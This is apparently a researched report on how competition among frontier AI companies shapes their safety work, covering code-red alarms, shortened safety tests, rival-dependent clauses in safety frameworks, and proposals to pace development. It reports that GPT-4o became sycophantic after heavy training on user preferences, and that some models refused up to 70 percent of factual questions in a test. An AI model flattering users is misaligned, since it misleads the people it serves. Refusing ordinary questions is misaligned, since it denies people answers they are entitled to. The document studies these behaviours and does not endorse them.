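Less is publicly known about forecasting than about the other channels. OpenAI's job ads for risk analysts don't show how often forecasts reach executives or how accurate past forecasts were.

Companies do not publish a full schedule of this work, so many of the owners and delays in the table are estimates based on job advertisements and known cases.

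| Channel | Who does it | How often | Delay before feedback | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of rivals' models | Research, product and competitive intelligence staff | At each major release | Days | Selected comparisons |
| Leaderboards | Outside sites, followed by research teams | Continuously | Days to weeks | The rankings |
| Usage and revenue | Product and finance teams | Daily for the company's own products, monthly or quarterly for rivals' | A day to three months | Selected totals, outside estimates |
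| Recruitment | Managers and recruiters | Continuously | Days for a departure, months for its effects | Advertisements, some moves |
| Social media | Staff at every level | Continuously | Hours | The posts |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Safety teams, some outside testers | Before major releases | Days to weeks for a score, years or never for whether it was right | Summaries |
| Red teams | Safety teams, outside experts | Mostly before releases | Days to weeks for a finding, unknown for what they missed | Summaries |
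| Misuse investigations | Security and threat-intelligence teams | Continuously | Days to months after misuse begins | Selected cases |
| Forecasting | At OpenAI, Strategic Intelligence & Analysis | Unknown | Often years | Very little |
| Incident reports | Support, safety and legal teams | As reports arrive | Weeks to months after harm begins | Lawsuits, press reports, some statements |

The delays are the clearest difference between the two groups, and they would exist even if the company spent equally on both. They are one reason risk work is harder to measure in the two-task model.

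### The search for unknown risks

Most of the risk channels look for harms that someone has already thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies also commit to searching for new kinds of harm. It scores each of 12 companies' safety frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

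All 12 companies scored between 0 and 10 percent on searching for unknown risks. A score of 10 means that a framework barely mentions the idea. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teams might find new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for emerging ones. None of the 12 described a deliberate effort to discover categories of harm not yet on its list. Scores for classifying known risks were higher, with OpenAI at 63 percent.

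The developer Cohere left out the danger of AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control, explaining that the methods for studying how likely such abilities are had "limited" maturity. That may be fair, but evidence about a new danger is nearly always immature at first, so a company that waits for mature methods is in effect choosing to ignore weak signals.

These scores apply to documents, not daily practice. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research publication, but Stelling and colleagues did not count it because they could not tell whether the company still used the practice. They also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. A company may also search harder than its framework promises, because it is hard to write a firm commitment to find something unspecified.

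The low scores are not evidence of crowding out either. Competition would be a plausible cause if companies under heavy competitive pressure had scored much lower than the others, but all 12 scored close to zero, including companies well behind the leaders.

### Emergencies at Google and Meta

Competitive alarms are more informative than routine work because each has a date, so an observer can compare what people did before and after it.

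OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's management soon declared a "code red" because the chatbot could threaten Google's search business. In December, The New York Times reported that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety (which handles abuse and harmful content) and other departments to help develop and release AI products. In January 2023, the newspaper described an internal presentation about a "Green Lane" programme to speed up approvals by the staff who checked that products were fair and ethical. According to the presentation, Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

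Of all the alarms, this one has the most direct evidence of an effect on safety work. Google moved safety staff and planned faster reviews in response to a competitor. But there is no public list of what Trust and Safety stopped doing. Some of the people it lent to product teams may have worked on making the new products safer, in which case their safety work would have moved rather than stopped. Plans in a presentation can also change before anyone carries them out.

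Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company had held its chatbot back because it "still had a lot of issues", and that in other circumstances it would probably have launched a few months after OpenAI. Goldman connected those issues to Google's later embarrassments, such as historically inaccurate pictures of people and a search summary that recommended eating glue. Neither example is good evidence that the alarm displaced safety work, because both came more than a year after it. Kahn and colleagues also explained that the pictures resulted from an attempt to make the model less likely to produce offensive images.

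Meta's alarm was narrower and followed the January 2025 release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that seemed to match the best American ones at a much lower cost. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta responded by setting up four "war rooms" of engineers. Two studied how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, one studied what data it had used, and one considered how to redesign Meta's own Llama models. It is not publicly known which projects these engineers left behind or whether safety staff were affected.

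### OpenAI's colour codes

OpenAI ranks its emergencies as yellow, orange or red, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said its leaders had declared code reds several times to focus staff on one topic, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude had each prompted one.

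OpenAI has also declared an emergency over harm to users rather than competition from rivals. In spring 2025, according to the Journal, it declared a code orange over ChatGPT's sycophancy and put more resources into understanding and fixing the problem. It did so after users had been hurt, so the episode shows that the company can respond to harm but provides little evidence of how well it anticipates harm.

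A second code orange followed in October 2025. The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to the investigation reprinted by The Star. His goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Public accounts do not identify the people who changed jobs or the work they put off.

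Safety work evidently continued that month. OpenAI announced changes to GPT-5 that reduced the rate of responses falling short of its mental health guidelines by 65 percent. Most of that work probably began before the alarm, so it isn't evidence of how the alarm affected new projects. Turley's message is still troubling, because he presented the weak appeal of a safer product as part of the competitive problem. Once executives see it that way, each further safety improvement looks likely to lose them users.

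The best-documented alarm is OpenAI's code red of 1 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT two weeks after Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. He encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible. The number of employees who moved is not public. The surge was to last eight weeks and end with a new model in January.

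The work Altman postponed included advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora. Nobody has reported that he postponed safety work. Kahn and colleagues noted that OpenAI had been counting on several of the delayed projects for revenue. Attention to a rival therefore displaced other work, but the known losses were commercial. The delays may even have reduced the risk teams' workload for a few weeks, since delayed products such as the health agent no longer needed urgent safety reviews.

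Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, described the code red as a way to define what "can be deprioritized". A list of postponed products would not show whether safety staff informally joined the surge or had to wait for computing time.

The surge could also have affected safety through the work it sped up. Altman's first priority was "better use of user signals", and he gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where the company should be. User signals are records of which of two answers people preferred, and ChatGPT collected them millions of times a day. OpenAI had relied heavily on them to train GPT-4o. The Journal reported that early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, and the signals later contributed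 to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Altman responded to an emergency about a rival by telling staff to make more use of a training method that had already caused harm. OpenAI said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances such feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. A company that has learned how a method goes wrong may be able to use it safely. But OpenAI would then have needed to do more safety testing than usual during the surge, and we don't know whether it did.

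OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in the second week of the alarm. Executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model, according to the Journal. Improving it could mean making it faster, more accurate or safer, so the disagreement was not necessarily about safety. Simo said that the model had been in the works for months and that the code red had not directly determined its release date.

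### From emergency to routine

By 2026 it was becoming hard to tell when an alarm was over. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* reported that Simo told employees in March that Anthropic's success should be a wake-up call. She said "we are very much acting as if it's a code red", but doubted that it made sense to declare codes for everything. OpenAI later shut down Sora to free computing power for other models.

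Google formed an elite team in April 2026, partly because its researchers thought Anthropic had better coding tools. Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to staff that the company must "turn our models into primary developers" of code, according to The Decoder. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reports that Google changed its top AI leadership in August to try to regain the lead.

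Google DeepMind's safety framework lists AI that does machine-learning research as a possible danger, and Brin's goal of a model that writes most of the company's code is a step in that direction. When a rival's success leads a company to pursue an ability that its own framework flags, the company needs more risk work to keep the same level of protection, so a safety team of constant size would fall behind.

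A permanent alarm is also less useful as evidence because there is no calm period to compare it with. If OpenAI has been in something like a code red since December 2025, it has had no recent calm period.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

The most specific report of reduced risk work did not involve a declared alarm. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models' safety from months to days. She had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests. Some testers had less than a week to examine the reasoning model o3, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article.

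One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into the work. If o3 had an ability that was equally hard to find, testers with a week and the same methods would almost certainly have missed it. To fit six months of work into one week, they would have had to work about 26 times as fast. Automation may make that possible for tests with fixed questions, but it is less likely to do so for open-ended exploration, in which a tester notices something odd, thinks about it and tries something else.

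Criddle also reported that OpenAI had promised to test modified versions of its models, but had done so only in a limited way and on an older model. In such a test, staff train the model further on specialized material, such as virology data, to see how dangerous it could become if someone set out to misuse it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that without these tests companies might underestimate the worst risks. Another complaint was that OpenAI tested nearly finished versions of its models and then released slightly different ones.

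OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had made the process faster. It said that there was no agreed recipe for testing modified models, that its methods were the best available, and that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The article meets two of the three conditions for good evidence of crowding out. It compares an earlier period with a later one, and people familiar with the matter named competitive pressure as the cause. But it lacks documents, and it can't rule out other explanations. GPT-4 involved more unknowns than o3, and by 2025 OpenAI was releasing several models a year, which would have made six months of testing for each one very hard even without rivals. Competition is, however, a large part of why companies release models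 so often.

Some of this has outside support. METR, a research group that tests AI models, wrote that it had "relatively little time" to examine o3, less than it had for OpenAI's earlier model o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR could speak only for its own access, but it made the complaint under its own name. Together, the two accounts make it likely that at least some outside testers had less time. It is less certain that OpenAI's total testing effort fell, because automated testing inside the company could have grown over the same period.

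### When rivals prompt safety work

Competition has also led to safety tests that might not otherwise have happened. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. Almost all the models it tested from both companies were sometimes sycophantic. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

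A rival is in some ways the ideal tester because it has the skill and computing power, uses tests that the developer has not trained its model to pass, and has no reason to be lenient. The exchange gave both companies information that they could not easily have produced alone. But it was only a pilot, and the models were already in public use, so the findings came too late to affect their release.

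Ordinary competitive testing can also cover safety. Wired reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing, and the handling of requests involving self-harm, child abuse and defamation. The same set-up served both purposes, which is what a negative k in the two-task model would look like in practice. Anthropic then cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tools, which Anthropic considered a breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but the dispute shows that a commercial conflict can put a source of safety information at risk.

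DeepSeek's rise prompted similar work. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model was the worst the company had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons. Anthropic had an interest in making a rival look dangerous, but the test was still safety work, and it dealt with a danger that Anthropic's own models could pose.

None of these examples shows that either company did more risk work overall. The people who tested a rival's model might otherwise have spent those weeks testing their own company's next model. Neither company has published the staffing figures that would settle this.

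### How leaks shape the record

Most of what is known about the alarms comes from leaks, which overrepresent messages sent to many people. An executive who declares a code red writes to the whole company, while a worried tester might write to a dozen colleagues. Suppose each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of passing a message to a journalist. A memo to 3,000 employees then has a 95 percent chance of leaking, and a memo to 30 has a 3 percent chance. If a company had ten alarms of each kind in a year, the public would hear of nine or ten about rivals and probably none about risk.

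Although the numbers are invented, leaks do exaggerate how much alarms about rivals outnumber alarms about risk, which makes companies look more absorbed by their rivals than they are. But leaks may also understate how often competition displaces safety work, because a manager who quietly shortens a safety test also tells only a few people, so most cuts of that kind would stay secret.

The people who talk to journalists are not typical either. Someone who thinks the company tests its models well has little reason to call a reporter. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarizes an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. According to that report, some employees had begun to suspect that their leaders were too focused on winning the race to care about safety. That many interviews are worth taking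 seriously as evidence of the mood in a company, but they are weaker evidence of executives' motives, which most employees can't observe.

Repeated coverage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* both retold the Financial Times report, so all three articles rely on the same eight witnesses. Companies also dispute some leaks, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

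Leaks are also uneven between companies. Most of the known alarms come from OpenAI and none from Anthropic, which could mean that Anthropic is calmer about its rivals or that fewer of its memos leak.

### Dominance or displacement

Attention to rivals is dominant if a company responds more readily to signals about competitors than to signals about harm, whether or not its risk work shrinks as a result. The evidence fairly well supports this for OpenAI. Its leaders have declared emergencies over DeepSeek, Claude, slowing growth and Gemini 3, and are known to have declared only one over harm. Leaks may give a biased picture of these alarms, but their timing also suggests dominance. Altman declared a code red two weeks after Gemini 3 appeared, before OpenAI had suffered most of the losses it feared, while the code orange over sycophancy came only after users had been harmed. There is too little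 evidence to judge Google or Meta.

Competitive alarms probably displaced safety work in two cases. Google's response to ChatGPT reportedly included moving safety staff and speeding up ethical reviews, and OpenAI appears to have given some testers much less time with o3 than earlier testers had with GPT-4. Neither case shows how much protection the public lost, if any. In OpenAI's December 2025 code red, the best-documented alarm, the work known to have been displaced was commercial. A list of the safety tests OpenAI planned and completed during those eight weeks would show whether safety testing was displaced too.

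## How rivals enter the companies' own risk rules

Some AI companies' written rules direct decision-makers to consider rivals in safety decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how OpenAI meets Californian and European law, lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for the company's risk assessments. Anthropic has promised to publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards if it uses that information to justify going ahead despite high risk. People who study rivals therefore supply some of the facts for risk decisions. Their work can improve those decisions, but a company can also use it to justify weaker safeguards.

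### When a rival's conduct changes the rules

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger OpenAI tracks. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are. OpenAI's leadership decides which safeguards to require after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations.

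The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, Fortune reported that month. Its conditions are fairly strict, but the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards depends on those of the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and a rival released a comparable system with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4, provided it judged the effect on overall risk to be small, because 4 is still more protective than 3.

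OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary assessments. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence about other companies' safeguards. OpenAI did not attach the clause's conditions to this step. It promises to publish any context that was decisive in a release decision, so outsiders should learn of a rival's influence if the company judges it decisive.

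Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company dropped this promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

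People disagree about how firm such promises ever were. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that an early account of the promises did not explicitly mention pausing unilaterally, but thought it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless others do not".

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its firmest promises to delay depend on what it knows about competitors.

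| Rule | What the company must know about rivals | What it may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, less careful rival | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, subject to the other conditions |
| Anthropic, clear lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
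| Anthropic, careful rivals | Strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have such a model can make strong safety arguments | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| Anthropic, better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

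A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In an amended securities filing dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The promises about competitors therefore no longer concern a remote possibility.

Anthropic has separate rules for justifying a risk by comparison with rivals. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is smaller, it must publish an analysis. The analysis must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees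 the policy, normally approve such reports. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI may relax its rules only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so the stricter rule stays in place if it can't tell. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful, so uncertainty about them means it hasn't promised to delay. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its judgment.

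In 2025, Google DeepMind added a broader reservation to its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on what other companies did. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they would do much less for society if only some companies adopted them. The warning did not specify a danger level or any evidence the company must have before holding back a safeguard. Google has since revised the framework twice, and the April 2026 version is cited here as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

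Meta's change is harder to interpret. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The matching sentence in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, promises only to implement the measures in a table. Neither sentence mentions rivals. The measures could include stopping development, so the new wording alone does not establish that Meta weakened its commitment.

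### The argument from added risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both base their clauses on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make a weapon, a second model with the same ability gives them little they did not have. The second company should therefore compare the world with its release to the world without it, where the rival's model is already available. OpenAI argued in an April 2026 cybersecurity plan that advanced capabilities tend to spread quickly as techniques circulate and competitors adapt. If so, holding back a model would prevent harm only for a while, though the delay might give defenders time to prepare.

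Risk can accumulate when every company reasons this way. Suppose total risk is 4 points, each release adds 1, and each of four companies allows itself to add up to 2. If each company releases one model, total risk doubles to 8, even though each has used only half its allowance. If the allowance resets with each release, a second round raises the total to 12.

The argument also becomes easier to make as the situation gets worse, if a company judges each release by its proportional increase. The release that takes the total from 4 to 5 raises it by 25 percent, while the last release, from 7 to 8, raises it by only 14 percent. An industry-wide limit of 6 points would have stopped the third release, but someone would have to enforce it and decide which two companies could go ahead.

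The example assumes that risks add up, which is not always true. If a rival has released a dangerous model that anyone can download and use without safeguards, a well-protected model with the same abilities may add almost no risk. The risk of a company losing control of its own AI system is different, because a rival's unsafe system does not make the company's own system any safer. If four companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one is 34 percent. The argument from added risk is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

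Companies can limit the upward drift by measuring from a fixed date. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace rare experts whom a team would need if, for example, it had only the best AI models of 2023. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI measures help with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't make a new model look less dangerous by either standard. Meta defines its weapons thresholds by "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker. If it measured uplift against the tools available at the time, each release by a rival would make the next Meta model look safer.

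### What a company would need to know about its rivals

Companies defend these clauses by arguing that restraint could do harm. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

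The argument could be right only if rivals are close enough to take the lead during the pause, are less careful, and intend to keep going. A company that is a year ahead can pause for three months and still be ahead. If its closest rival has equally good safeguards, losing the lead may cost it a lot of money without making the public less safe.

Information about these facts varies widely in quality. Tests of a rival's public model give a fair idea of what it can do and how easily its safeguards fail. A company knows much less about unreleased models. Google, for instance, had no direct way to check Altman's claim that a forthcoming OpenAI model beat Gemini 3. A rival's internal safeguards are even harder to observe, because outsiders depend mainly on what the rival publishes. The rival's intentions can also change after one meeting.

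Conditions that cover every competitor are especially hard to meet. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors and was 90 percent sure of each one's safeguards, it could be only 59 percent sure of all five, assuming its errors were independent. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgment.

An executive who wants to release a model has a reason to judge that rivals are close and careless, and the available evidence will rarely prove her wrong. A focus on rivals may already affect how she interprets safety findings, and these frameworks let her act on that focus openly and within the rules. The required publications help, since outsiders can at least check what a company says about its rivals' public models.

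Companies can also slow down without first resolving these questions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI cited its own security problems and a model's growing hacking ability, and did not make either step conditional on rivals' actions. The case weakens any claim that competition makes all unilateral restraint impossible, but it does not refute Anthropic's argument, because a short pause puts much less of a company's lead at risk than an indefinite one.

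OpenAI also said it would revise its framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. After Astra's release, other companies could include it in the baseline for their own arguments about added risk.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Economists have studied how companies would behave if they could see each other's progress, or if there were no prize to compete for. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as summarized in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can race forever only if the risk is low. Pacing, or deliberately holding back speed, is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's capabilities. This is probably because a firm that slows down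 in return for a rival's restraint has to notice if the rival speeds up again, which was easy in the race experiment but is hard for AI companies. Better competitive intelligence could therefore make restraint easier.

Gan's own model has three companies, which he calls labs, and covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. The risk of catastrophe rises with capability and speed, and falls as the labs accumulate safety knowledge.

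Gan took two starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He then calculated that under a common rule setting the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and carry about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe.

Racing labs go faster than that for two reasons. They compete for the prize, and each counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates. Gan compares these causes using a hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. With N labs, the hurdle is

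N × (r + c),

where r is the cost of waiting a month for future income and c is what a lab loses in the contest by arriving a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent. At racing speed the hurdle is 8.3 percent, so with three labs c must be about 2.5 percent. The table shows the hurdle with and without each cause, in percent a month.

| | No contest | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Lab counts all the danger it creates | 0.25 | 2.8 |
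| Lab counts only a third of it | 0.75 | 8.3 |

The two causes multiply each other, so each one's share of the gap depends on which is removed first. Ending the contest first cuts the hurdle from 8.3 to 0.75, which is nearly the whole gap. Making labs count all the danger first cuts it to 2.8, so the contest then accounts for much less of the gap. Gan found the same pattern in the chance of catastrophe. The contest explains over 90 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule if he removes it first, and 65 percent on average over both orders. When he assumed a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, those figures fell to 69 and 44 percent.

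These shares come from a model, not from measurements of real companies. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The contest in his model therefore includes any other motive for speed, such as pride or a belief that faster AI will save lives. His method fails when the period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed behaviour. The model leaves out what customers gain from earlier AI and what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe.

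Gan's policy results are more useful than the exact shares. If one lab adopts the coordinated pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. This supports Anthropic's view that it can't fix the problem alone. But rivals do slow down in Gan's calculation, whereas Anthropic fears they would take the lead.

More safety work wouldn't be enough either. In the model, when every lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. If that is even roughly right, a company could shield its risk team from every alarm about rivals and most of the danger would remain, because it also depends on how fast the whole industry moves.

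### Agreements to slow down

If restraint by one company achieves little, the alternative is for all of them to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call.

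Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, audits can make each step safer but don't change how much each lab gains by going faster.

Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. If a takeoff like the one in Gan's model involved six generations of AI, waits of that length would lengthen it from 18 months to about 30 to 36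 months, still far short of 69 months.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, since large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and Amodei runs one of the companies that would benefit. But the waiting period would hold back the companies with the strongest models the most. Whether the law protected these companies from competition would depend largely on how small a developer it covered.

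OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper of October 2026, also supports pacing through both joint action by companies and government measures that change companies' incentives. In it, OpenAI promised to offer specific proposals on pacing soon.

Competition law restricts what rival companies can agree among themselves. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examined how US law might apply to cooperation on safety. He counted an agreement to pause development when a model breaches a safety threshold among the useful forms of cooperation, but identified restrictions on output, division of markets and exchange of sensitive information as possible legal problems. A joint pause could look like a restriction on output because it is meant to delay products.

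Felstead notes that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage companies from cooperating. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Felstead recommends official guidance and legal safe harbours that would protect specified kinds of cooperation. A waiting period set by law, like the one Amodei proposes, would be less likely to raise this fear because companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a private deal.

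Competition law also makes it harder for companies to get the information that pacing requires. To trust a joint slowdown, each company would want to know what its rivals' unreleased models can do and how fast they are training the next ones, but competitors can't safely exchange that kind of information. Independent evaluators with access to several companies could check this information and report only whether each company was keeping to the agreed pace.

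## Where foresight and risk teams sit in relation to leadership

Companies put foresight staff in different parts of the organization, which affects what they can achieve. Rohrbeck and Hans Georg Gemünden, a professor of innovation management, studied this through 107 interviews at 19 multinational companies, including Volkswagen, Philips and Deutsche Telekom. They found that foresight teams play three roles. As initiators, they give product developers new ideas based on customers' needs, new technologies and rivals' plans. As strategists, they help executives decide which fields to enter and which projects to fund. As opponents, they challenge current projects by questioning their assumptions and looking for outside changes that could ruin them.

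A foresight team that acts as an opponent to development projects needs to attend their meetings. At one company, a foresight unit of six full-time staff regularly attended project presentations, milestone meetings and review workshops, where they confronted the developers with what they had seen elsewhere.

The opponent role appears to be rare. According to a Wikipedia article on Rohrbeck's research, only a small number of firms had adopted it. Rohrbeck and Gemünden did not publish a count of firms, but of the 531 interview quotes they counted, 263 were about initiators, 217 about strategists and 51 about opponents. Spotting competitors' products early, just one part of the initiator role, accounted for 56 quotes, more than the whole opponent role. These counts are a rough guide, since a quarter of the interviews took place at Deutsche Telekom and people may talk less about a role they find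 uncomfortable.

Even an opponent of this kind may not anticipate harm to others. The aim was to make the company's innovations more successful, partly by telling developers that another firm was ahead. One interviewee mentioned the possibility that a study would prove mobile phones cause cancer, but the danger he saw was that "our business model is gone forever".

Battistella (2014) compared eight telecommunications companies with differing foresight ability. They had between 550 and 120,000 employees, according to a summary by Futurescreening (2014). Some had a dedicated foresight unit, while others relied on close ties between strategy, research and marketing or set up projects for particular questions. Battistella concluded that a company could build its foresight system more on structure or more on culture, and that the chief executive's leadership seemed to matter in either case. Control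 systems could make foresight projects cheaper and quicker to set up, but could not guarantee good results. These conclusions are tentative because eight firms in one industry are too few to test them.

Neither study examined teams that protect outsiders from a company's own products. For such a team in an AI company, it is useful to know who it reports to, whether it can choose its own questions, whether it sees models before release, whether it has stop authority, and whether it has continued after its first head left. The last helps show whether the team's influence depends on one well-connected person.

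### OpenAI's short-lived teams

OpenAI has created several foresight and risk teams since 2023, and most have not lasted. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member at the time. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to use over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team had wide freedom in its research but no known power over releases.

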